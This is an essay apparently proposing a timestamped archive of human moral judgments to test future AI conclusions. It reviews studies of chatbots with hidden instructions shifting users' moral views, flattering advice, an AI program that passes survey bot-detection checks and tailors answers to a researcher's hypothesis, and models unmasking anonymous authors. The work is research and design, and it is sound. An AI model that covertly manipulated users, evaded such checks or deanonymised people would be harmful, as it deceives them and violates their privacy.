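People's moral judgments have never been free of influence. Singer points out that many people's views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia come from nearly 2,000 years of Christian dominance, even if those people no longer believe in Christianity. It may seem arbitrary to worry only about AI's influence while preserving judgments that churches, schools and newspapers have shaped.

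Whether a judgment is independent enough to serve as evidence depends on what it is used to test. A judgment about euthanasia that comes from a Catholic childhood is a poor test of Catholic teaching. It may still be a reasonable test of what an AI concluded in 2040, though an imperfect one, because the AI learned from a great deal of writing by Christians. Older influences also differed between families and countries, so some of the errors they caused should cancel out across a large archive, whereas a few widely used AI models could push everyone in the same direction. Many people already consult chatbots, so an archive begun now would record judgments less influenced by AI than later ones, but few would be entirely free of its influence.

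A more hopeful objection is that AI may improve people's judgments. It could give the housing officer facts about both applicants, describe life in a wheelchair, and point out that the officer tends to favour people who write good letters. This would bring the officer closer to Rawls's conditions. If judgments improve in this way, it would be odd to prefer the older, worse ones.

That may well happen, but an archive would be useful even to people who don't prefer the older judgments, because it would let them compare those judgments with the newer ones. They need the comparison because people will feel that they see more clearly whether AI has enlightened them or merely persuaded them. Rawls's 1951 paper suggests a way to tell the difference. When a principle leads people to abandon a judgment, it is desirable, though not essential, to find that the old judgment rested on a factual mistake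 or a narrow bias. If the officer can say "I had assumed that the stairs were only an inconvenience," the change is probably an improvement. If thousands of people have changed their minds and can't name anything they got wrong, there is more reason to suspect the AI.

### An archive from a slave-owning society

An archive of considered moral judgments made today could be used to defend our own moral errors. If scholars in a slave-owning society of 1800 had recorded the considered judgments of a thousand respectable citizens to help later thinkers check new moral ideas, most of the citizens would have said that slavery was acceptable, and opponents of abolition would have cited the archive against abolitionists.

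Rawls's conditions would exclude much of this material. Slave owners stood to gain from their answers. Citizens who condemned slavery might have suffered for it. The enslaved people had no fair chance to state their side. And if the scholars thought only white property owners could be competent judges, they were defining competence as Rawls said ideologies do, by race or class instead of by traits that help people know things.

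But the same conditions would exclude some of the best evidence. Enslaved people had an enormous personal stake, so the rule against gain would leave out their testimony along with their owners'. An early abolitionist's judgment would fail the test of stability, because most judges disagreed. An owner who felt a doubt when a family was sold apart would fail the test of certainty. Knight makes a similar point about people on the far right who feel some pull towards equality but have little confidence in it. If they must discard their hesitant judgments before they start, they may lose the ones that could have changed their minds.

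An archive should therefore use Rawls's conditions to label judgments, not to exclude people. It should record what each person stood to gain, what they knew, whom they had heard from and how sure they were, so that later readers can decide how much weight to give each judgment. If slave owners would have approved of slavery whether or not it was wrong, their approval is no evidence that it was right. The same applies to people who agree with an AI because they are repeating what it told them.

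Labels would not remove the danger completely. Scholars in 1800 might not have thought to record whether anyone had listened to the enslaved, and we are probably overlooking something comparable. That is a good reason never to treat an archive as a set of verdicts to obey. Developers who trained an AI to reproduce the judgments of 1800, or who refused to consider any conclusion that conflicted with them, would be preserving slavery. Someone who treats the same judgments as evidence asks why people made them, and may end up rejecting every one. Philosophers can also give such judgments too little weight. Baderin allows philosophers to reject the public's judgments, but thinks that those who persistently refuse to adapt their theories to them aren't seriously using the method.

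The same archive can be strong evidence against one AI conclusion and very weak evidence against another. Suppose an AI in 2040 argues that the surgeon may operate and that farming salmon in crowded pens is a grave wrong, while most people in an archive from 2026 disagreed on both points. Those who condemned the surgeon mostly had nothing to gain, could easily imagine being either the young man or one of the patients, and agreed with people who held very different moral theories. Anyone who accepts the AI's conclusion about the surgeon should be able to explain what they all missed. Many of those who accepted salmon farming ate salmon, had never seen the pens and knew little about whether fish feel pain, and the fish couldn't object, so the archive would give people much less reason to doubt the AI about the salmon.

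## How AI use alters moral judgments and the record of them

Suppose a researcher asks nurses to write down whether a surgeon may kill one healthy person to save five patients, so that people in 2040 can compare the answers with an AI's conclusion. One nurse changes position after discussing the case with a chatbot and writes down the new view. Another, in a hurry, pastes in a chatbot's answer without forming a view. The researcher receives two tidy paragraphs, but only the first records a nurse's judgment, though one influenced by AI.

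Psychologists have run experiments on changes of mind like this since ChatGPT appeared. Pasted answers have mostly worried survey researchers and journal editors.

### Advice about trolleys and laptops

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. Each American participant then read one of these answers before judging either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem. Some participants believed the answer came from a human moral adviser. In the bridge version, this supposedly human advice reversed the majority's view, and advice labelled as ChatGPT's had almost as much effect.

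Most participants didn't notice the influence. When Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgments they said they would have made differed according to the advice they had read, so many participants must have been wrong about its effect on them.

The study has two weaknesses. It recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later say correctly what the advice was and who gave it, and people who remember advice may be the ones it affects most. It also gave everyone advice, so the results show how much people's judgments differ after opposite advice, but not how much the advice changed the judgments they would have made without it.

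The same team's follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), removed the arguments and found the recommendation alone just as influential. Landes and colleagues used a newer model and more ordinary dilemmas, measured people's views before and after the advice, and also found good reasons no more persuasive than none. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Advice to take the selfish option moved people about 8 points towards it on a 100-point scale, but when the model gave absurd reasons, the same advice moved them about 7 points away from it.

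Distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people much from its influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) tested 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but they still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

A few experiments found no effect. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people reported die rolls and could make money by lying. Advice to be honest from GPT-2, a very early language model, made no difference, while advice to lie made people much more dishonest. Landes and colleagues also found larger changes after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. People may be more willing to follow an AI when it gives them permission to do what they already wanted.

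### How long the effects last

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues followed 124 people for three weeks. The participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without help. The model gave about half the participants arguments based on moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a person, and gave the rest arguments based on consequences. The researchers scored each person's rule-based and consequence-based thinking separately.

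Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based thinking and 0.98 in consequence-based thinking, with each group scoring higher on the kind of thinking its model had argued for. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically vary. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. A gap of 0.53 means the average person who had talked to the rule-based model still scored higher on rule-based thinking than about 70% of the other group.

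A second experiment with 274 Americans included a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with this group, users of the rule-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking, and users of the consequence-based model scored 0.67 higher on consequence-based thinking. The researchers also asked about 11 proposed policies that the models had no instructions to discuss, including legal euthanasia and compulsory military service. Their analysis linked the rise in rule-based thinking to less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The consequence-based model had no such indirect effect on support for any of them.

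Lyu and colleagues take the lasting gap as a sign that participants had absorbed the models' principles. That is plausible, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. For half the acts, a chatbot with hidden instructions then tried to make harsh ratings milder and mild ratings harsher. For the other half, participants had a chat about something other than morality.

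Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people had given mild ratings. Ratings of the acts in the neutral chats hardly changed. The published standardised effects range from 0.18 to more than 2, depending on the comparison, so the rating points are a better guide to the size of the change.

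The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the last two measurements could easily be chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the effect. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, so even a lasting change in one moral judgment may not spread to a closely related one.

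Neither study followed people for more than about two weeks after the conversations. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on factual beliefs that had a longer follow-up. Short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Changes in moral judgments might last as long, or friends and events might soon reverse them.

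### Ordinary chatbots and convergence

In both experiments, the researchers told the models which way to argue. Most people use chatbots without such instructions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. In that study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six popular models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on topics such as taxes, voting and energy, and a control group chatted about travel.

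The policy conversations lasted about 10 minutes, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. On an eleven-point scale, people's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI policy. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include some random variation. Answers to policy questions also mix moral judgments with beliefs about what would work.

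Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that people were coming to agree with one another, as they might if everyone consulted the same few models. The spread of opinion rose slightly, though not clearly more than in the control group, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same. One possible reason is that chatbots tend to side with whoever is talking to them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which several models gave more flattering and agreeable advice than people did.

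But the six models, from six companies, also moved average opinion in very similar ways. Views can shift in the same direction without converging. If three people rate an act 2, 5 and 8, and AI moves each up a point, they still disagree as much as before. Asking more people would not cancel out a shared shift like this in an archive.

### Quick answers and considered judgments

These experiments mostly measured quick answers. Krügel's participants spent about five minutes on the whole study. Lyu's had two or three exchanges with the model about each dilemma and heard arguments from only one side. Rawls required judgments that people feel sure of and have reached after looking into the facts and hearing both sides, and none of the experiments singled these out. A nurse who has cared for dying patients for 20 years may be much harder to persuade about the surgeon than someone who first hears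 of him in an online survey.

Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) show that people can react very differently when an AI disagrees with them. One participant had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI described the situation as ambiguous. Another reread the question and concluded that their own answer had been the more moral one. The disagreement seems to have made the second person's judgment more considered, but interviews can't show which reaction is more common.

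AI could also make judgments more considered by informing people. The proposals in *DeliberationBench* came from earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts. Where those polls had shifted average opinion, talking to a chatbot tended to shift it in the same direction. The travel chats showed no such pattern. So AI may change people's views partly as good information would, though Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar results don't prove a similar process.

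This seems to conflict with the finding that people follow a bare recommendation as readily as a reasoned one, but the difference may come from the questions asked. Most people have a lot to learn about ranked-choice voting but very little about whether to keep a promise to an uncle. If that explains the difference, AI's influence is most suspect where the facts are simple and the disagreement is purely moral, as is often true of the cases philosophers use to test principles.

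We also know little about how AI affects judgments with real stakes. *Tailored to you* cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice about their health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. That suggests AI's influence extends beyond hypothetical dilemmas. But following advice about a job is different from giving up a firm moral conviction, and nobody has yet properly tested whether AI can lead people to do that.

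### Survey answers without a person behind them

According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), earlier experiments found that writing assistants with slanted suggestions changed both what people wrote and their later attitudes, often without their noticing. In other cases, AI supplies the text and the writer's opinion has little influence on it.

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys without human involvement. The program gives a language model an invented age, income, education and home state, and keeps track of the model's earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It types one key at a time and makes plausible typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. One question asked humans to type 17 and language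 models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

The most worrying result for an archive of moral judgments is that the program could guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that supported it. An archive meant as a check on AI might then contain answers that an AI produced to match its guess about what the archive's founders hoped to find.

Westwood showed that such fraud is possible and cheap, but did not measure how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that the paper overstates the threat and conflates several separate risks. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. Two of the group have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded this was not yet happening. Two of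 the study's researchers work for Prolific, but an outside expert on survey fraud called the analysis rigorous. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher who investigated suspected bots reports finding people abroad with poor English who wanted the payment.

Fully automated respondents are therefore probably still uncommon, but many real respondents get help from AI. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of participants reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. The figure doesn't show how often they did so, and some users may not have admitted it. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) examines this practice and its connection with answers becoming more alike. Checking identities wouldn't prevent it, because the people who paste in AI answers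 are who they say they are.

Readers cannot reliably identify and remove AI text by eye. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written them. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They also agreed more with justifications they believed were human, whoever had written them. An editor who removed everything that seemed artificial might therefore also remove views the editor disliked.

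### AI text in philosophy papers

Software detects AI writing in long texts better than human readers do. Noichl used an open-source detector called MELD to estimate that about 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. MELD's developers trained it on texts whose origin they knew. It turns each word fragment into a set of numbers that reflects the surrounding text, then compares these numbers with prototypes of human writing and of writing by several families of AI models. The closer a text is to the AI prototypes, the higher its score.

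The detector gives only a score, so someone has to decide how high a score counts as AI writing. A low threshold catches papers lightly edited with AI but also flags more papers written entirely by humans. Noichl set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. On the developers' own test texts, a threshold this strict caught 99.7% of AI writing.

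A simple formula shows how much the estimate depends on these error rates:

True AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

If the detector flags 12% of the 2026 material, the formula gives these results. The 5% and 60% are made-up figures that show the effect of larger errors.

| Human text wrongly flagged | AI text caught | True AI share |
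|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 11% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 7% |
| 1% | 60% | 19% |

The false-positive rate could have risen since 2022 if philosophers who read a lot of chatbot prose have begun to write like it. The detector could also be missing more AI text than it did in its developers' tests, because newer models write differently. Noichl suspects that MELD is worse than the best commercial detector at identifying text from the latest models. So the true share could be well above or below 12%, but a large rise since 2022 is hard to attribute to detector error alone.

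AI writing also appears to be increasing in American philosophy dissertations. For *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026), a team that studies dissertations checked them with a different detector. The team found AI writing in the abstracts of 1.3% of those from 2024, 7.8% from 2025 and 11.1% from 2026, though only about a quarter of the expected 2026 dissertations were available. The 2026 figure for science and engineering was 29%.

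Noichl counted text that had gone through a model in any form, including translation and polishing, so none of these figures means that AI wrote 12% of philosophy. For comparison, according to Leiter Reports (2026), a detector found AI-written content in 15.2% of this year's law review articles, but that content made up only 1.1% of the articles' words.

Detectors miss ideas that a person has taken from AI and put into their own words. Marin (2026), a philosopher who reviews papers for journals, complains in *Recognizing LLM-generated ideas* that nobody can prove when a model has shaped a paper's argument. Marin lists warning signs, such as vague claims that existing research is not deep enough, but models learned that habit from human-written papers.

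For moral judgments, this gap matters more than the wording. A philosopher may use AI to polish a paragraph about the surgeon without changing their view, or may take a view from a chatbot and write every word alone. Detection is also less reliable on very short texts, and Noichl excluded anything under 1,500 words, so the detector would be little help with a two-sentence survey answer.

### Who is left to ask

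*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million users early in 2026. In September, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. Other companies' chatbots add to the total, but billions of people still don't use any chatbot regularly.

Those people don't represent humanity well, though. Many are children or have no internet access, and others avoid AI on principle. Religious communities may not be less influenced by AI, even though they have their own moral authorities. Zheng et al. found that more religious people were more open to asking AI for moral advice, as they were to seeking moral guidance from many other sources.

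A better plan is to look for people who haven't discussed the question at hand with AI, whatever else they use it for. In the control groups, chatting about travel did not move people's policy views the way discussing the policies did, and Teng's neutral chats left moral ratings almost unchanged. So someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails may still have an independent view of the surgeon. AI may still influence some of these people, though. Lyu's rule-based model seems to have affected views on policies it wasn't instructed to discuss, and people also pick up AI's opinions from friends and newspapers.

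Landes and colleagues expect people to ask AI about duties to family, or about choosing between their own interests and other people's, far more often than about sacrificing strangers. On this approach, judgments about those everyday matters are therefore the most urgent to collect. There is more time to collect judgments about killing a patient for his organs, because most people have probably never asked a chatbot about it.

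The method of collection matters as much as the question. Researchers can still mostly collect judgments uninfluenced by AI from ordinary people who answer face to face, on a subject they haven't discussed with AI. Paid online surveys are already a poor source of written reasons, because a substantial minority of participants use AI to write them and nobody can reliably tell which ones. Researchers have the least time left to collect uninfluenced judgments from professional philosophers. Most recent philosophy papers contain no detectable AI text, but the share that do is rising quickly, and philosophers have more reason than most people to discuss the surgeon case with a chatbot.

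## How to build a dated archive of moral judgments

Several large surveys recorded people's moral judgments before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. They contain millions of judgments but very few of the reasons for them. A new archive would therefore add most by recording why people judged as they did, how sure they were, and whether they changed their minds.

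### What existing surveys recorded

PhilPapers, an index of philosophy research, surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020, and as of early 2025 it listed no later survey. The 2009 survey had 3,226 respondents, including 1,803 with a doctorate or faculty post in philosophy. In 2020 the organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed at least 50 questions. Of those who answered the trolley questions, 63% said one ought to throw the switch, but only 22% said one ought to push the man off the bridge. Respondents could say whether they accepted an answer or only leaned towards it, which is a rough measure of confidence, but they had no place to explain their answers.

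The 2020 results also show that verdicts can depend on the order of the cases. Philosophers who saw the bridge case first were about 12 percentage points less likely to favour throwing the switch. If the archive doesn't record the order, a later reader could mistake this effect for a change in moral views.

The World Values Survey covers far more people, with over 450,000 questioned in 120 countries since 1981 (Policy Institute at King's, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). Interviewers ask people to rate, for example, how justifiable abortion or euthanasia is on a ten-point scale, but don't record their reasons or confidence. The 2017–2022 round and a European sister survey together reached more than 156,000 people (European Values Study, *new dataset versions*), nearly all of them before ChatGPT was released. The next round began in January 2024 (Center for Political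 Studies, *WVS World Values Survey*). Comparing the two rounds will give a first indication of whether moral judgments changed as chatbots spread, though much else changed in those years.

The Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016, asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. It collected about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. The visitors were volunteers who clicked through cartoon dilemmas quickly, so the size of the dataset doesn't make the sample representative or the judgments carefully considered.

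Deliberative polls come closer to considered judgments, because organisers question people before and after they read about and discuss an issue. But most of these polls are about policy, and organisers rarely link what people say in discussion to their individual answers.

Researchers have also collected people's values for use in training AI. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and recruited in late 2023. Participants described their values in their own words, reported how familiar they were with language models, and then talked with 21 models and rated the replies. The researchers discouraged them from using AI to write their answers. Only 10% said they were not at all familiar with language models. PRISM is a useful precedent for recording AI exposure, but its statements of values are mostly general, with honesty,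 hard work and empathy among the common themes. Participants also chose their own topics to discuss, so researchers can't compare how they judged the same case.

| Record | Dates | Sample | Reasons | Confidence | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers surveys | 2009, 2020 | 3,226 respondents, then 1,785 philosophers | No | Roughly | No |
| World Values Survey | Since 1981 | Over 450,000 people in 120 countries | No | No | No |
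| Moral Machine | From 2016 | Millions of volunteers | No | No | No |
| Deliberative polls | Since the 1990s | Random samples, usually of a few hundred | Mostly only in discussion | Rarely | Yes |
| PRISM | Late 2023 | 1,500 paid participants | General values only | No | No |

### Models trained on old texts

If surveys don't record people's reasons, later researchers might try to recover them from books, newspapers and court records. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used such texts in *ProgressGym* to study how moral views change. They gathered 38 gigabytes of writing from 1221 to 2022 and trained two versions of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on the texts of each century from the 13th to the 21st. They then asked the 18 resulting models thousands of questions about dilemmas, values and worldviews, and reduced each model's answers to 19 scores.

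These scores let Qiu and colleagues set tasks for other AI systems, such as predicting the values of later centuries from those of earlier ones. They hope that an AI that has learned how moral views progress will be less likely to lock in the errors of its own time. But more than 99% of their documents are in English, and they concede that the models seem to reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. One possible reason is that Llama 3 was trained on the modern internet before it was trained on any medieval text.

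Newer projects avoid that problem by training models from scratch. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model only on text from before 1913. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used another such model, Talkie, which was trained on nothing written after 1930. Their 240 participants talked to either Talkie or a modern model and tried to predict its moral judgments. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today.

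Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive.

A model of 1900 is hard to check on moral questions because nobody in 1900 systematically recorded answers to them. A dated archive would let researchers in 2040 check a model of 2027. They could train the model only on human writing from before 2027, ask it about the archive's cases, and see how often it gave the verdicts and reasons that people actually gave. If it did well, they would have some basis for asking it about cases that nobody had thought of in 2027, which the archive could not cover.

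### What each record should contain

A stranger should be able to tell from a record what the participant judged, on what basis and under what influences. The table lists each field with an example entry for an invented participant. The example case is about a duty to family because judgments on such everyday matters are the most urgent to collect.

| Field | What it should hold | Invented entry |
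|---|---|---|
| Case | Exact wording, language and position in the running order | Shown first, in English: "Before he fell ill, Ruth promised her father that she would never put him in a care home. He now has dementia and needs someone with him day and night. Ruth can keep her promise only by giving up her job. A good home nearby has a free room. Would it be wrong to move him there?" |
| Judgment | First answer, and answer after reflection | First: wrong. A week later: not wrong. |
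| Reasons | The person's own words, with the recording | "I thought, a promise is a promise. But he was scared of being dumped somewhere and forgotten, and she can see him every day. If it was a bad home I'd say no." |
| Confidence | A figure from 0 to 100 for each answer | 60, then 80 |
| Information given | Everything the person read or heard | Two pages on dementia care, and statements from a woman who nursed her father at home and a man who lives in a care home |
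| Time allowed | The limit and the time used | 10 minutes at first (used 4), then 45 (used 30) |
| AI exposure | General use, use on this subject, contact through other people, and help during the session | Asks a chatbot for recipes most weeks. Has never discussed care or promises with one. His sister has asked one about their mother's care. No devices in the room. |
| Background and stake | Anything in the person's life that bears on the case | Bus driver, 54. His mother, 81, lives alone. |
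| Date and place | When and where, and who was present | 9 and 16 March 2027, a public library in Leeds. One interviewer watched both sessions. |
| Consent | Who may see what, for which uses, and how to withdraw | Answers and confidence are public. Only approved researchers may see the rest. No AI training. He may withdraw until 2032. |

If the archive kept only the final answer, nobody could see that the driver had changed his mind, or that he did so by asking what the father had been afraid of. His last sentence also lets later readers see when his verdict would stop applying.

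The questions about AI should be about what people did, not whether AI influenced them, because people often don't notice its influence. The sister matters because the driver may have picked up an AI's opinion from her.

The archive should keep the recording even if it has a transcript, because AI transcription can tidy up hesitant speech, and hesitation is part of the evidence. Scanned pages pose a related problem. According to Yakura and colleagues, the builders of Talkie avoided using modern AI tools to read scans because these tools can insert present-day facts into old text.

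### Proving the date

In 2040, someone who dislikes what the archive contains may say that its keepers wrote or altered the records later. They can guard against this with a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. With the widely used method SHA-256, the string has 64 characters, however long the file is. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given one. The procedure has four steps:

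1. The archive finishes the file and stores exact copies. Even saving it in another format would change the hash.
2. It computes the hash.
3. It sends the hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. It can also print the hash in a newspaper, where nobody could alter every copy.
4. Years later, anyone with the file computes the hash again and compares it with the signed or printed one.

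If the two match, the file existed in exactly this form by that date. The service never receives the file, so the participants' answers stay private. If a record is very short, though, someone could guess its contents by computing the hashes of "wrong" and "not wrong" and checking which one matches. The archive can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each record before computing its hash.

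An archive can date a million records with a single timestamp. It can hash each record, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash is left, then timestamp that one. To prove that a particular record was included, the archive needs to supply only about 20 other hashes, since doubling 20 times gives roughly a million. If a participant withdraws, the archive can delete their record but keep its hash, and everyone else's records can still be verified.

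A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so a file stamped in 2027 could contain answers from 2019. It doesn't prove that a participant was sincere, or even real. A dishonest organiser could also stamp a hundred versions with different answers and later reveal only the convenient one. To rule this out, the archive should announce each collection before it begins, with the planned number of participants, and enter a single final hash for it in a public register.

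Above all, a timestamp doesn't prove that a human wrote the text unaided, because a pasted chatbot answer can be hashed in the same way. Software can help a little. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, and Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI's in 98% of them. This improves on detectors that look only at wording, but a story contains far more evidence than three sentences about a care home. A statement from an interviewer who watched the driver answer without using a phone is better evidence, and the archive can hash it together with the record.

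Hash methods also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under an older method, SHA-1. A dishonest archivist who could do this could prepare two versions of a record, timestamp their shared hash, and later present either one as the original. The archive should therefore use two unrelated hash methods and get new timestamps before the old ones weaken.

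### Whom to ask, and how often

Sampling across cultures is hard. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies to balance their sample, but it was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. To learn what people in rural Indonesia think about promises, researchers have to ask them in their own language and keep the original answers alongside the translations. They also need cases from there, because Ruth's choice is strange in places where care homes hardly exist, for reasons that have nothing to do with promises. Local researchers could write half of the cases for each country, with the other half the same everywhere.

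How many people to ask depends on what the answers are for. If a random sample of *n* people splits about evenly, the 95% margin of error is roughly 98 ÷ √*n* percentage points. That is about 6 points for 300 people, which is enough to tell a large majority from an even split, and about 11 points for an age group of 75 within that sample. The formula doesn't apply to volunteers, because recruiting more of them doesn't correct for the ways their views are unusual. To learn people's reasons, 50 long interviews with very different people may be more useful than 5,000 ratings.

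The cheapest way to get a random sample is to use one recruited for an existing survey. World Values Survey teams already recruit people across the world, and fieldwork for the European Values Study began in December 2025 and continues through 2026, according to its *Survey 2026*. Teams from either survey could invite some of the people they have interviewed to a longer session about a few cases.

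Researchers should also question the same people more than once. Suppose 70% of a sample condemn breaking Ruth's promise in 2027 and 55% of a new sample do in 2030. People may have changed their minds, or the two samples may have differed from the start. Researchers can tell which if they question the first group again, and can check whether those who had discussed such cases with AI changed more. That wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, since people who already had doubts might be more likely to ask it. The Dutch branch of the World Values Survey has a panel of this kind, with rounds in 2012, 2020 and 2026 (Boukes's *World Value Survey*). A panel has its own bias, because an interview may prompt people to think about a case for years or ask a chatbot about it. Researchers can check for this by adding some new people in each round and comparing their answers with the panel's.

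The organisers of the 2020 PhilPapers survey told respondents that they would keep the answers for possible follow-ups. They could ask a few hundred of these philosophers about the switch and bridge cases again, this time recording their reasons and AI use. The archive would then have each philosopher's verdicts on these cases from before and after ChatGPT's release.

Supervision protects the record from AI help, but people may give a respectable answer because an interviewer is listening. The driver could instead write his first answer alone at a desk in view of the interviewer, seal it, and only then explain it aloud.

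### What an archive can promise about anonymity

People speak more freely about moral questions if they think nobody will know who they are, but work by Desai and colleagues makes anonymity harder to promise. They gave AI models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public, but Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, the figure rose to 76% when the model was also given the conference's public list of reviewers.

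*What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) discusses an earlier version of the study, which found nearly the same rate for private reviews. Those reviews came from only six writers, and the larger test removes the doubt raised by that small sample.

The models mostly identify people whose public writing is already familiar to them. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none of those by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. On the discussion site Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by very active users and 2% of those by users who had not recently posted in the same forum. It also identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000.

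So the bus driver, who has published nothing and spoke for two minutes, is unlikely to be identified by his style for now. A philosopher with 40 published papers is much more likely to be identified, especially if the archive publishes a list of its participants.

People can also be identified by what they say. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work. Using ordinary AI models with web search, Li found the exact publication for six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A later study, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), found verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group in 53 of the 1,250 interviews.

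Li and Anthropic disagreed about what participants had agreed to. The interview script for one group assured participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details. It said its redactions were only a courtesy. Both accounts may be accurate, but a participant who heard the assurance could easily have expected more protection than the consent form gave.

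Having an AI rewrite the answers is a partial defence. When Desai and colleagues tried it on a smaller set of private reviews, two other models' success rates fell from about 41% to about 15%. Rewriting would defeat the purpose of this archive, though, because it would put the driver's reasons in an AI's words. Removing names and workplaces does less damage, but it wouldn't have stopped Li, who matched people by their ideas.

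The archive's organizers can promise to store names separately, limit who reads the reasons, and forbid attempts to identify anyone, but they can't guarantee that every attempt will fail. A consent form might say: "We will not publish your name. Someone who reads your answers may still work out who you are, and this may become easier." Participants could also choose to sign their judgments, and many philosophers might do so.

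If participants are warned honestly, the archive will lose some of its best evidence. People who think their employer, church or government is doing wrong, and who could suffer for saying so, may decline to take part or may give cautious answers. The safest record for them may be a verdict and a confidence score with no written reasons, though this is much less informative.

### Access and cost

The archive would be most useful if anyone could read it, but publishing all of it would expose participants and let AI companies train on it, which would spoil it as a check on their models. The cases, verdicts, confidence scores and hashes can be public, while access to the reasons can be limited to approved researchers on secure computers that don't allow copying. If these researchers analyse the reasons with AI, they should use only services that don't train on what users send, as Desai and colleagues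 did.

The archive should also seal perhaps a fifth of its records until 2040. Institutions in three countries could each hold part of the key, and any two parts would open the records. No single government or company could then read the records early, and they could still be opened if one institution were lost.

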